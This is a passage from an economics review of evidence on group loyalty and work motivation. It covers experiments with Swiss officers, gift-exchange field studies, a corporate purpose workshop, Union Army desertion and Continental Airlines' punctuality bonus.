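Punishment changed more. Without competition, judges mainly punished players who had kept their points, but under competition they punished players for belonging to another platoon. When the partner was also an outsider, a player from another platoon who had cooperated lost about 4.9 deduction points, while a player from the judge's own platoon who had kept his points lost about 1.6. The experimenters worked out the bonus before subtracting any punishment, so judges were paying to hurt cooperative rivals without helping their own platoon win it.

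March and Simon had proposed that competition among members weakens their attachment to a group. In this study, competition between groups strengthened cooperation within each one, but in a way that would harm an organisation containing them all. *Competition and Conflict Between Organizational Groups*, an earlier summary of the study, compares the bonus to a "group of the month award". A company that gives such an award might get teams that work harder but withhold information from one another. Simon's official who fought to keep the vaccination programme in her own agency would do the same harm without any bonus.

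### Three weeks together or a shared digit

Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, tested whether officers would favour a group that had no shared life. They sorted another 230 officers from the same course into groups by the last digit of their social security number, which is random, and explained this to them. These officers played the same games. Their choices in all three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma were as follows.

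| Group and setting | Officers choosing | Cooperated with outsiders | Cooperated with own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, no competition | 116 | 50% | 69% |
| Platoon, competing for a bonus | 165 | about 50% | about 86% |
| Same last digit, no competition | 106 | about 50% | about 60% |

Sharing a digit raised cooperation by about 10 points, half the effect of sharing a platoon. This estimate is too uncertain to show that a shared digit matters, and the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance. The results in the table are therefore consistent with the idea that living and working together creates attachment, but they do not establish it.

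The judges provide better evidence. Those who shared only a digit with a player who kept his points assigned him about 1.5 fewer deduction points. Judges who shared a platoon with such a player showed him no leniency, but they punished more when the victim was from their own platoon. An employer would much prefer the second pattern, because leniency towards colleagues protects slackers, while anger on behalf of a colleague who has been let down protects cooperation, as in Kandel and Lazear's analysis of peer pressure.

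However, the three Swiss papers all rely on the same 228 officers for the platoons without competition, so they are not independent confirmations. A fluke in that group would affect every comparison.

### Generosity, envy and who gets the benefit

Chen and Li measured how group membership changes what people want, using 24 small games and 562 participants, most of them students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, students joined a Klee or a Kandinsky group depending on which painter's work they preferred. They then discussed two more paintings with their group online, divided tokens between other people, and played the games with members of both groups. Participants in the control condition played the games without belonging to a group.

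Chen and Li used the choices to estimate the weight w that a player gives to the other person's earnings, with the remaining 1 − w going to her own. A player who is ahead will give up $1 if the other person gains at least (1 − w)/w dollars. The estimated weight was 0.474 for an insider, who would have to gain at least $1.11, and 0.323 for an outsider, who would have to gain at least $2.10. When there were no groups, the weight was 0.427 and the minimum gain was $1.34.

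When the other person was ahead, the weights were much lower. Players gave an outsider a weight of −0.112, so they would sometimes pay a little to reduce his lead. For an insider the weight was −0.008, or practically zero. Shared membership removed their envy of a better-off insider but did not make them willing to sacrifice anything for him. This casts doubt on the idea that this kind of identification explains loyalty to an employer, since a company and its owners are usually richer than the clerk who stays late for them. She may, however, think she is helping poorer customers or colleagues, in which case identification could still explain her loyalty.

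Players were also about 19 percentage points more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for a kind act, and 13 points less likely to punish an insider for an unkind one. Pairs from the same group earned more than mixed pairs, mainly because mixed pairs earned significantly less than people who played without groups. Same-group pairs earned only slightly more than people who played without groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing people into groups reduced generosity towards outsiders more than it increased generosity towards insiders.

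Chen and Li then removed parts of the procedure to see what produced the effect. Assigning people to groups at random worked as well as grouping them by their taste in paintings. The online discussion raised people's reported attachment to their group by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, but significantly changed their behaviour in only one of the 24 games. Reported attachment may therefore be a poor measure of what people will do.

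### People who ignore groups

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In the main version of Chen and Li's experiment, only 39% of participants treated insiders and outsiders differently. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, suggested that bias may depend more on a person's general tendency to show it than on the history or nature of the groups.

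In a 2020 paper, Kranton, Sanders and two colleagues had the same people divide money in minimal groups and in groups based on politics. Members of political parties favoured their own side more than independents with the same opinions did. But party members were also more biased in the minimal groups, which meant nothing, so attachment to the party did not fully explain their bias. The researchers called people "groupy" if they changed their behaviour depending on the other person's group. Others, whether generous or selfish, treated everyone the same.

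If this is right, some of what looks like loyalty to a firm is a trait people would carry to any firm. An employer could gain by hiring groupy people, but they might attach themselves to their department or shift as readily as to the company. People who ignore groups can still be good colleagues, since some are generous to everybody. Akerlof and Kranton's insider would then describe only some of a firm's workers.

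*Discrimination in the laboratory* (Lane, 2016) pooled 441 results from 77 economics experiments and found statistically significant discrimination against the other group in only about a third of them. Some of the remaining results may also hide bias, because small experiments can miss small effects. If sharing a digit raises cooperation by 10 points, an experiment with 106 officers would detect it less than one time in five.

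Discrimination was stronger between groups that experimenters had created than between ethnic groups or nationalities, and stronger still between socially or geographically distinct groups. This is evidence against the idea that the more real a group is, the more its members favour it. In an earlier version of the analysis (Lane, 2015), bias was much stronger when people divided money between others and had none of their own at stake, so tasks like Tajfel's probably overstate loyalty.

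### Getting a group to aim high

A group may help its members even when none of them has to make a sacrifice. Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011), studied a game in which two people each choose an effort between 110 and 170 and earn the lower of the two efforts minus 0.75 times their own. Each earns 42.5 if both choose 170 and 27.5 if both choose 110. If one chooses 170 and the other 110, the first loses 17.5 and the second still earns 27.5. Choosing 170 instead of 110 therefore pays only for someone at least 75% sure that her partner will also choose 170. Two departments that each need the other's work before a deadline are in a similar position.

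The experimenters had 216 people play this game 50 times, changing partners at random. Without groups, effort drifted down towards the minimum. Belonging to a "red" or "green" group alone made no significant difference. But when group members first worked together on the paintings, pairs from the same group chose about 24 points more effort than people without groups, and effort moved towards the maximum in all three sessions. Pairs from different groups did no better or worse than people without groups.

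Chen and Chen explain this through preferences. In their model, people reach high effort if they give a partner's earnings at least a third of the total weight. Confidence would explain the result just as well, because a selfish person who expects her group to choose high effort should choose it too. People in same-group sessions also had only five possible partners, against 11 without groups, so they met the same people more often and could learn what to expect from them. The experiment supports Simon's view that a shared "we" helps people to act together, but it provides little evidence about loyalty.

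The effect of group identity also depends on which identity people have in mind. In *Which Hat to Wear?*, reminding people of their ethnic identity made them less likely to choose high effort in a game of this kind, while reminding them of their shared school made them more likely to choose what was best for both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What executives notice

These games test what people want for their group. There is less laboratory evidence on how identification affects what members notice, and it is older. In 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long business case about a steel firm and asked them to name the most important problem facing a new president. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named the need to clarify the organisation, compared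 with four of the other 18.

If department had no influence, the chance that at least five of the six sales executives would name sales would be only about 3%, so the result is probably not a coincidence. But the sample is very small. The result could also reflect expertise rather than identification, since someone who has spent 20 years in sales may be better at spotting sales problems even if she cares nothing for her department. Three of the five others who named sales were accountants, whose work included analysing which products made money. They noticed what their work had taught them to notice, rather than the concerns of accounting.

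James Walsh repeated the exercise in 1988 with 121 managers and found little sign that their specialism narrowed the range of problems they saw. In 1997 Janice Beyer and her colleagues found a different effect, which they called selective imperception. Managers' experience made them overlook problems in other fields more than it drew their attention to problems in their own.

This leaves Simon's claim with little support from the method he chose to test it, but the method was not well suited to the claim. March and Simon had argued that departments narrow attention by filtering the reports that reach people and by surrounding them with colleagues who share their view. In a classroom, everyone reads the same case alone. The sales manager who never considers the faulty gearbox at work may well notice it as readily as an engineer if someone hands her the factory's records, even though her department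 does limit her attention.

### What control does to willing people

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld used a laboratory experiment to test Ghoshal and Moran's complaint that distrust creates the behaviour employers fear. A worker had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the employer received 2 points for each. Before the worker decided, the employer could impose a minimum or leave him free to choose. A selfish worker would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a selfish employer should always impose one.

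Most employers did not impose a low minimum, and they received more as a result. With a minimum of 5, workers gave about 12 points when the employer imposed it and 25 when she did not. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17.5 and 23. The difference practically disappeared only with a minimum of 20. Many workers said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Control forces selfish workers to give more, but it may lead willing workers to give less. Suppose that without control half of the workers would give nothing and half would give 40, an average of 20. A minimum of 10 raises the selfish half to 10, so the average rises only if the willing half still give more than 30. The net effect depends on how many workers are willing and how strongly they react.

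Those numbers varied when Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the low and medium treatments four times with 476 students. Some workers again gave less under control, but the losses were mostly smaller than in the original experiment and usually too small to make control a mistake. The safest reading is that control discourages some people and that Falk and Kosfeld's figures are near the top of the range.

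Group membership also affects how workers react to control. Paolo Masella, Stephan Meier and Philipp Zahn (2014) found that control could backfire whether or not the employer belonged to the worker's group. Workers did not expect an employer from their own group to control them and resented it when she did, while they saw control by an outsider as hostile. A firm that has persuaded its employees that they belong may therefore have more to lose by starting to check on them, as Akerlof and Kranton's strict supervisor does.

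### How far this resembles a job

None of these experiments includes the kind of organisation that matters to Simon. The Swiss officers helped one another rather than the army, and a partner who receives 40 points is easier to care about than a company whose profit rises by $5,000. The officers also risked about $4, while the clerk's evening was worth $100 to her, and people who give up $4 for a comrade may not give up $100 for an employer.

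Random assignment makes the Swiss results credible, but it also removes the matching that firms depend on, in which employees and employers choose each other. In Besley and Ghatak's model, much of the benefit of a mission comes from this matching. The officers had no say in their platoon, so their 19 points may understate the loyalty of people who applied to join their organisation. The figure may also overstate loyalty in firms, because employees can come to dislike an employer over the years, and three weeks may be too short for a platoon's members to let one another down.

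Attachment to a group could weaken or strengthen over time. Chen and Li found that 56% of participants distinguished between groups when they played immediately after joining one, against 39% after about half an hour of other group activities. They suspected that the effect of a mere label wears off. Among the officers, three weeks together had produced friendships and a readiness to defend one another. If the effect of labels fades and shared work builds attachment, a company's logo and slogans should do much less for loyalty than the way it organises people's days.

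## Field experiments at work

Researchers can also experiment on people doing real jobs. In the simplest design, they advertise a few hours of clerical work, hire the people who apply and treat some of them differently from the rest. Because the job is a one-off, nobody has a promotion to win or an informal understanding to protect, so a selfish worker should do only what the pay rewards. But workers also have no time to become attached to the employer, so these experiments are better evidence about the motives people bring to a job than about the motives an organisation creates.

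### A raise that nobody expected

In the 1950s the sociologist George Homans described young women who worked as cash posters at an American utility company. On average they exceeded the firm's minimum standard by 15%, although most of them neither wanted nor expected promotion. Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, argued that such effort follows a group's norm for a fair day's work, and that firms may pay more than the market wage to raise that norm. Each side gives more than it has to, so economists call the arrangement gift exchange.

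In *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993) tested the idea in a laboratory market with more workers than jobs, in which workers earned nothing extra by exceeding the minimum quality. Most employers still offered well above the lowest wage they could have paid, and on average workers responded with enough extra quality to make the higher wages profitable.

The laboratory workers made their choices within an hour or two and did no actual work. For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) hired 19 students to type details of library books into a computer for six hours. Recruitment posters had promised $12 an hour, but nine of the students learned just before starting that they would get $20. In the first 90 minutes those nine entered an average of 51.7 books each, against 40.7 for the others. The lead shrank to about four books in the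 next 90 minutes and to less than one in each of the last two 90-minute periods.

Over the whole day, the raise cost $48 per student and produced about 17 extra books from each, or nearly $3 per extra book. At the original wage, a book cost 44 cents. Gneezy and List concluded that they would have done better to pay everyone $12 and hire more students.

Gneezy and List saw the same pattern among 23 students who collected donations door to door. Those who unexpectedly got $20 an hour instead of $10 raised $11.00 an hour before lunch, against $6.40 for the others, but after lunch the figures were $7.03 and $6.63. Tiredness might explain this, so they looked at 13 of the students who came back the next morning. The better-paid ones still did no better. Gneezy and List suggest that people soon get used to a new wage and stop seeing it as a gift.

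Both samples are very small. Three of the nine well-paid typists account for about two-thirds of their group's decline, while two others hardly slowed down, so different students might have produced a different pattern. Still, narrow self-interest does not easily explain the early burst of effort, since a selfish student would have taken the raise without working harder. If the extra effort does fade within hours, gratitude for one pay rise is a poor substitute for the attachment Simon had in mind.

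### Envelopes that count and envelopes that don't

If people are already working about as fast as they can, someone who becomes twice as keen to help may speed up by only a few per cent. To judge from output how a gift has affected a worker's motives, a researcher also needs to know how much the same worker would speed up for money.

DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, varied the pay for each extra piece of work, the value of that work to the employer, and surprise gifts. In their model, a worker carries on until the burden of one more piece equals p + A, where p is the piece rate and A is the value in money she places on doing the piece for her employer. If she cares about the employer's gains, A = α(v − p), where v is the value of the piece to the employer and α is the weight she gives to each dollar the employer makes. If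 α is 0.2 and she earns no piece rate, A is 6 cents when the piece is worth 30 cents to the employer and 12 cents when it is worth 60. If she acts from warm glow, A is the same in both cases.

Their first experiment took place on the University of Chicago campus, where 446 people spent a six-hour working day preparing fund-raising letters in ten rounds of 20 minutes. The employer and the pay changed between rounds, with the employer usually changing from one charity to another. One charity paid $7 a round whatever the output, another paid $3.50 plus 10 cents an envelope, and a third paid only 20 cents an envelope. The workers were told how much each envelope usually brought in, which was about 30 cents, or 60 cents when a donor had promised to match the gifts. There were also two training rounds, after which the researchers threw the envelopes away, as they had said they would.

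A 20-cent piece rate raised output by four envelopes, or 12%, compared with no piece rate. At the same piece rate, workers filled 3.5 more envelopes, or 10%, when a charity would use them than when the envelopes would be thrown away. Doubling the charity's return raised output by only 0.6 envelopes, or 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

People who cared only about pay would have worked equally hard on envelopes that would be thrown away. Part of the 10% may come from practice, because each training round introduced new material and came just before the real work. But DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for learning in their model and still estimated that workers gave 0.46 as much weight to the charity's usual return as to their own pay. That weight is worth about 14 cents an envelope, nearly as much as a 15-cent piece rate.

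If those 14 cents had come from concern for the charity's income, they would have grown when each letter brought in twice as much. By the model's estimates, output would then have risen by 6 or 7%, but it rose by 1.7%. The estimate of α was almost exactly zero.

### Staying on after the job is done

By the same figures, doubling everything that motivated a worker in this experiment would have raised her output by only about 7%, so people can speed up very little. Deciding whether to stay longer is different, and closer to the decision of the billing clerk, who gave up a Friday evening.

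In the second experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues hired 300 people at $60 each to enter data for two hours. A research assistant then paid them, accepted the work and asked whether they would help for up to another hour. Some were offered nothing and others 25 or 50 cents a minute. In the third experiment, 2,000 online workers each checked 40 postal addresses for $1.60, and the researchers then asked them to check up to 20 more. In each experiment, some workers received an unexpected gift of a quarter of their original pay before being asked to continue unpaid. The average amounts of extra work were as follows.

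| What the worker was offered | Extra minutes in the office | Extra addresses online |
|---|---|---|
| No pay | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| No pay, after a gift of money | about 8 | about 6 |
| A quarter of the original rate | not tried | 8.4 |
| Half the original rate | 15.6 | 9.7 |
| The full original rate | 29.9 | 12.6 |

People did work unpaid, but not for long. The 2.5 minutes in the office were worth $1.25 at the rate they had just been earning, and most people did not stay at all. The billing clerk, by comparison, gave up something worth $100 to her. The 20 unpaid addresses online would have taken about five minutes, and the average worker did roughly a fifth of them.

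Again, the size of the employer's gain made no clear difference to how much people worked. In the office, half of the workers heard that getting the extra data that day was "really valuable to us". They stayed about two minutes longer than the others, which could be due to chance. Online, some workers read that each address they checked saved the university about 5 cents, and others read that it saved 10. The workers who read the higher figure checked slightly fewer addresses.

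Office workers who received a gift of $15 stayed 5.6 minutes longer than those who received nothing, and a thermos flask worth $15 added 4.2 minutes, or 6.6 if they got it before starting work. Online, a gift of 40 cents added 1.9 addresses. The gifts were a very expensive way to buy work. Each extra minute cost about $2.70 in gifts, compared with 30 cents when the employer paid 25 cents a minute. Each extra address cost 21 cents, which is more than it saved the university.

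### Why gifts changed hours but not speed

Before the last two rounds, some of the envelope workers learned that a charity would pay $14 a round instead of the usual $7, others learned that it would pay only $3, and others received a gift-wrapped thermos with the charity's name on it. Compared with workers on the usual pay, those on $14 filled 0.4 more envelopes, those on $3 filled about the same number, and those with a thermos filled 1.1 fewer. None of these differences is statistically significant. Earlier experiments with fewer workers had reported that a similar gift raised output by 25% and that a pay cut lowered it by 20%. DellaVigna and colleagues could rule out effects that large.

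They explain part of the contrast by the difference between working faster and working longer. If a gift makes a worker slightly keener to help, she works barely any faster but stays noticeably longer. After they adjusted for this, the gifts of money affected workers' motives similarly in all three experiments, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. The adjustment also casts doubt on the earlier results. If people in those studies could speed up no more easily than the envelope workers, a gift must have made some of them five to eight times as keen to help their employer, which is implausible for a gift as small as a thermos.

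The thermos increased extra work in the office but not output in the envelope job. In the 2016 version of their paper, DellaVigna and colleagues suggested that people form their attitude to an employer at first contact, so a gift in the middle of the job comes too late. The office experiment counts against this, because $15 given after two hours increased the extra time people worked almost as much as a thermos given at the start. A more likely reason is that the office workers were asked to stay, which gave them a clear way to return the favour. But a face-to-face request minutes after a gift also puts pressure on people. The researchers put a short check of the data between the gift and the request to reduce that pressure, though it can hardly have removed it.

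### Warm glow and the employer's gain

These experiments test a version of the case in which the invoice fault becomes ten times as costly. The workers behaved like the clerk with a warm glow. They cared whether their work would be used, but not how much the employer would gain from it.

The researchers use "warm glow" for any motive that does not depend on the employer's gain, including pride in useful work, the wish to look helpful and the belief that someone who takes a job ought to put in some effort. One result favours the last of these. In some rounds the envelopes held advertisements for a local grocery shop, and people worked somewhat harder for the shop than for the charities, at the same piece rate and for a similar stated return. Someone who enjoyed giving should have preferred the charities, but a norm of doing a proper job applies equally to a shop.

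The envelope workers' behaviour fits Akerlof and Kranton's account better than Simon's. Simon wrote in 1991 that members gain utility from their group's successes, which implies that they should work harder when the group has more to gain. Akerlof and Kranton's insider only wants to live up to an ideal level of effort. Her ideal need not change with the firm's profit, so she would behave like the envelope workers.

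The experiments are not a fair test of identification, though, because the workers had known their employer for a few hours at most. The workers may also not have fully taken in the figures. Online workers saw only one of the two savings, so someone who read that an address saved 10 cents could not tell whether that was a lot. This doubt applies less to the envelope workers, who saw both returns. But the difference was 30 cents an envelope, and it might take thousands of dollars to make somebody think about what the employer stands to lose.

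If employees generally act from warm glow, an employer can count on some unpaid help but cannot expect it to go where it is worth most. Somebody would have to tell employees which faults matter, so the employer would still need the manager whom loyalty was supposed to replace.

The employer might still pay differently because of these motives. Using their estimates for the envelope job, the researchers calculated that the most profitable piece rate was 3 cents if workers had no such motives and zero if they did, since people already worked hard enough without a piece rate.

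### Fruit pickers who spared one another

Loyalty to colleagues can cost an employer money. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) uses a British fruit farm's personnel records to compare two ways of paying its pickers. Under ordinary piece rates, a picker's effort did not affect anyone else's pay. Under relative incentives, her pay depended on how her output compared with that of the people around her, so working faster reduced their pay.

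In an invented example, ten people each pick 10 kilos an hour, and each earns $60 a day multiplied by her own output and divided by the group's average. If one of them speeds up to 11 kilos, the average rises to 10.1 and she earns $65.35. The other nine earn only $59.41 each, so her gain of $5.35 comes entirely from their pay. If all ten slow down to 5 kilos, everyone still earns $60 for half the work.

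The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under relative incentives. Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference to workers taking some account of the harm their speed did to others when pay was relative. But workers held back only when they could observe one another.

Pickers held back only when their colleagues could see them, which favours the economists who explain cooperation by repeated dealings. A picker who cared about her colleagues' pay for its own sake would have held back whether or not anyone could see her. People who work side by side all season can reward restraint and punish speed, but only if they can see who is working fast. This works like an ordinary relational contract, except that it is among the workers and at the farm's expense.

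The study rules out unconditional concern for colleagues, but it doesn't prove that the pickers were narrowly selfish. Someone who is glad to hold back as long as others do the same also needs to see what they are doing, and so does someone who would be ashamed to be seen picking too fast. The evidence comes from a farm's records of its own pay schemes, so it is weaker on cause and effect than evidence from an experiment that assigned the schemes at random.

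If these workers were loyal at all, it matters to an employer whom they were loyal to. Loyalty to the wrong group can also be a problem among managers. In a review of research on social motives in organisations, Ashraf and Bandiera (2018) note that bosses who favour members of their own group can harm the organisation as a whole, and that financial incentives, which appeal to self-interest, can reduce the favouritism.

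### Work for a cause

Besley and Ghatak predicted that people will work harder, and for a smaller bonus, when they believe in what their employer does. The envelope experiment gives a rough test, because the same people did the same task for several charities and a shop. They worked about equally hard for each charity and slightly harder for the shop, so the cause seems to have made no difference. But the workers had applied for a day's clerical work, not to support a cause, and the researchers randomized the order of the charities. The experiment therefore did not match workers with causes they believed in, as Besley and Ghatak's model does.

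There is better evidence that people care whether their work has any point. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning at Work*, describe a laboratory experiment in which Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid people to assemble Lego figures and varied what happened to the figures afterwards. This had large effects on how well and how long people worked. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner then hired people online to mark tumour cells in images and told only some of them that they were helping medical researchers, with similar results. The training rounds in the envelope experiment provide the same kind of evidence.

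Ashraf and colleagues also cite research in which people accept lower wages from organisations with a strong mission. This is a larger sacrifice than a few unpaid minutes, but it is less clear that people make it for the organisation. Someone who takes a pay cut to work on clean energy may be committed to that goal, like Simon's official with the vaccination programme, and may move to a rival that builds better turbines.

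In several experiments, people worked harder when the researchers gave money to charity in return for their effort, but DellaVigna and colleagues report that the amount given per unit of effort made no difference. So people may give a fixed amount of extra effort even to a cause they value, regardless of how much their work benefits it.

### A workshop on purpose

Nearly all these experiments lasted a day or less, but Ashraf and colleagues followed almost 3,000 employees of a consumer-goods multinational in 14 countries for two years. All were office staff at the lowest level of the hierarchy. The company had designed a programme called "Discover Your Purpose" for its senior leaders and was gradually extending it to everyone else. The researchers chose at random which employees to invite, and the company had the others wait until the study was over.

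The programme draws on the ideas of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who held that people are driven above all by a search for meaning. Participants spend two weeks on readings and exercises, then a day in small groups telling stories about what they loved as children, a challenge that changed them, an interest outside work and a success they are proud of. The group helps each person find a common thread and state it in one line. The company's head of human resources had arrived at "to be a firework artist", which reflected his childhood passion for fireworks and a rebellious streak. Finally, participants consider whether they can pursue their purpose in their present job. The head of human resources saw a connection, because a firework display depends on coordinating many separate explosions and his job depends on coordinating the creativity of many employees.

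Inviting employees to take part raised the share who left the company each year by 2.8 percentage points, from 13.2% among those not invited. Only about two-thirds of those invited took part, so the effect of taking part was about 5 points.

The invited employees also did better on average. Before the study, about one employee in ten had a performance score below the company's standard. Invitations cut that share by 2.6 percentage points, roughly half because weak performers left and half because those who stayed improved. The share of employees earning a bonus rose by 3.4 percentage points, with two-thirds of the increase due to departures. Strong performers hardly changed, whereas bonuses, by contrast, usually do most for people who are already good.

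Ashraf and colleagues explain the results with a model in which work that serves a person's own purpose is less of a burden. A worker's effort is

e = bθ(1 + λm)

where b is the rate at which the firm pays for results, θ is her ability, m is how much the job means for her purpose and λ is how clearly she sees that meaning. The workshop raises λ. With b at 0.5, θ at 1 and m at 0.5, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.6 increases her effort from 0.55 to 0.65 without any change in pay.

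But she now also sees the meaning of other jobs more clearly. In the model, a better match elsewhere is worth λθ²/8 times the difference in meaning. Let a unit of money be $100,000, and suppose that her present job scores 0.2 for meaning and another scores 0.8. The difference is worth $1,500 a year to her before the workshop and $4,500 after it. If her present employer pays $3,000 a year more than the other, the workshop leads her to leave a job she would otherwise have kept.

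### Purpose is not loyalty to the firm

This explanation does not depend on loyalty. The employees who stay work harder because the work has become less unpleasant, and nobody gives anything up for the company. A person also keeps her purpose when she changes jobs, as she would a skill, whereas the attachment Simon described is to one particular group. The workshop made people more willing to leave for a better offer, while Hirschman's loyal member stays despite one.

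The participants' own accounts fit this. When the researchers asked them how they had used their purpose, about half of the replies concerned their private lives. Invited men were also slightly more likely to take parental leave, which would be surprising if they had come to live for the company.

One result does suggest identification. Six months after the workshop, employees rated how far they and the company overlapped, on a scale that psychologists designed to measure closeness between people. Participants reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more overlap with the company than employees who had not been invited. They also felt closer to their colleagues and their manager, while their sense of overlap with the wider community did not change significantly. The programme seems to have brought employees closer to the company, even though it did not involve asking them to adopt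 the company's goals.

That finding is weaker than the figures on departures and pay. Fewer than half of the employees answered the survey, and those who had already quit presumably did not, so the invited group may look more attached partly because its least attached members had left. The study also cannot show that a sense of overlap caused anyone to work better.

The improvement in performance may also be overstated, because managers gave the scores. Most participants who answered a follow-up survey had told other people about their purpose, including their line manager, and a manager may give higher scores to someone who seems newly inspired. This bias can't affect the part of the gain that comes from employees leaving, which the researchers measured with scores from before the study, but the estimate of that part is imprecise and could be due to chance.

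The company's return depends on similar assumptions. The researchers put the cost at $1,119 per participant, of which about $400 was for lost working time and about $720 for replacing the extra people who left. To estimate the benefit, they assumed that a 2.5% rise in an employee's performance score meant a 2.5% rise in output. With the increase in pay subtracted and an allowance made for those who would leave anyway, the gain is worth $1,161 in the first year. The programme therefore barely paid for itself if the improvement lasted a year, but returned about 72% if it lasted two.

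The programme's success may have depended on trust between the company and its staff. In Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* (2026), Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, points out that the company promised not to misuse what employees revealed and not to cut the pay of those who became more motivated. She warns that such programmes can backfire if employees feel like "manipulated widgets". An employer who learns that his staff would do the work for less is tempted to pay them less, and they will not tell him so unless they expect him not to. This is the kind of relational contract Kreps described, so the employer's reputation may have contributed to the programme's success.

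If the company had relied on its own attendance lists, it would have wrongly concluded that the workshop made employees more loyal. Among employees outside the experiment, those who chose to take part were about 7 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those who did not. But the experiment shows that taking part made people about 5 points more likely to leave. The volunteers must therefore have been about 12 points less likely to leave to begin with, and they were also more often strong performers.

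## Company records, surveys and wartime service

The multinational's attendance lists were misleading because employees chose whether to join the workshop. Most evidence from real organisations has the same weakness, since nobody assigns people to employers at random. But this evidence covers whole careers, and it includes sacrifices that no experimenter could ask for, such as soldiers risking their lives in war rather than the $4 that the Swiss officers risked for one another.

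### Who deserted from the Union Army

More than a fifth of the white men who took part in the American Civil War died. The Union Army paid its soldiers little, and often late. Deserters had about a 40% chance of capture, and the army executed 147 of some 200,000. Costa and Kahn (2001) remark in *Cowards and Heroes* that a self-interested soldier would have deserted, yet over 90% of soldiers did not.

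Costa and Kahn studied the service records of 31,854 white soldiers in 303 infantry companies. A company had about 100 men, usually from the same area, and the army did not replace men who died or went home. The work was unskilled, and comrades could see who was shirking. They estimated how a man's risk of deserting varied with his own background, the make-up of his company, his likely commitment to the cause, and morale.

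They measured how mixed a company was by the probability that two of its men, picked at random, had different occupations. That probability is 50% in a company of half farmers and half labourers, and the average was 55%. They estimated that raising it by 18 percentage points, a typical difference between companies, made a man about 25% more likely to desert at any given time. A typical difference in the spread of ages added about 10%. Mixed birthplaces seemed to add about 7%, but that could be due to chance.

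Costa and Kahn then used the estimates to predict desertion in imaginary armies.

| Imaginary army | Predicted desertion |
|---|---|
| As it was | 9.4% |
| Each company uniform in birthplace, occupation and age | 1.6% |
| All volunteers from 1861, from strongly pro-Lincoln counties | 5.4% |
| No deaths in the company, and a Union victory in every major battle | 6.0% |

They conclude that the make-up of the company mattered more than ideology or morale. In their later book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, group loyalty mattered twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion. But the 1.6% is for companies where every man was the same age, almost nine typical differences from the average company. If each company had been less mixed by one typical difference on all three measures, the same estimates imply that about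 6.5% would have deserted. So the ranking of causes depends on how large a change in each one is assumed.

Men also did not join companies at random. Someone who enlisted with his neighbours may have been steadier to begin with than someone who signed up among strangers. Costa and Kahn allowed for town size, the year and whether the man had volunteered, but they had no record of his character.

### Fear of disgrace

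Soldiers in companies of similar men may have cared more about their comrades, or they may have been more afraid of their contempt. Letters home were not censored, so a man's neighbours soon heard if he had run away. Costa and Kahn estimate that a man who enlisted in a city of 250,000 was about 30% more likely to desert than one from a town of 2,500, as one would expect if he could return home unnoticed. They later found that deserters were more likely than other veterans to move away after the war, especially from places that had supported it, which suggests that disgrace made it hard to stay.

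Re-enlistment is a better test than desertion of motives that do not depend on punishment. When their three-year terms ended, soldiers could go home lawfully and without dishonour, yet about half signed on again. A cash bounty made men more likely to re-enlist, and companies tended to re-enlist together. But how mixed a company was predicted only desertion, not re-enlistment. Similarity therefore seems to have mattered mainly when comrades had an offence to punish, which suggests that it worked through peer sanctions rather than affection. However, fewer men faced the choice to re-enlist, so a weak effect would be hard to detect.

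Peer sanctions can't be the whole explanation, because selfish soldiers who could enforce any rule would have agreed to hang back from the fighting together instead of punishing cowardice. Costa and Kahn looked for signs of such agreements and found none, since a company's make-up did not predict how many of its men died in battle. Enough soldiers, or enough people at home, must have wanted the company to do its duty.

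Similarity does not always help the army either, since men who are loyal to one another may leave together as well as stay together. Costa and Kahn cite Peter Bearman's study of Confederate soldiers from North Carolina, which found that companies from a single locality deserted more. In Costa and Kahn's own data, artisans were less likely to desert when they served with many other artisans, but labourers were more likely to desert among other labourers.

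### A $65 bonus for 35,000 people

Peer pressure is also the leading explanation of an episode at Continental Airlines. In February 1995 the company promised its hourly employees $65 each for every month in which it ranked among the top five American airlines for punctuality. Because the reward depended on the combined efforts of 35,000 people, it should in theory have had practically no effect. If one baggage handler's best efforts all month raised the chance of success by 1 in 5,000, his expected gain would be 1.3 cents.

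Continental ranked last of ten airlines in 1994. In the first year of the scheme, its employees earned the bonus in ten months out of 12. That alone is weak evidence that the bonus worked, because the company also allowed more time between flights and replaced or rotated the senior manager at every airport (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011, *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*). Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless present evidence that the bonus itself raised performance. The 2000 version of their paper compares airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they were not. This is a good way to separate the bonus from the other changes, provided that those changes helped both kinds of airport equally.

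Knez and Simester suggest that the bonus worked because Continental's employees belonged to autonomous work groups whose members could watch one another. That explains how they noticed slackers, but it is less clear why they corrected them. If a group of ten has ten times the influence of one handler, its combined effort is worth 13 cents a month to each member, which is hardly enough to justify an argument with a colleague. The members must also have disliked carrying a slacker, or cared what the group thought of them.

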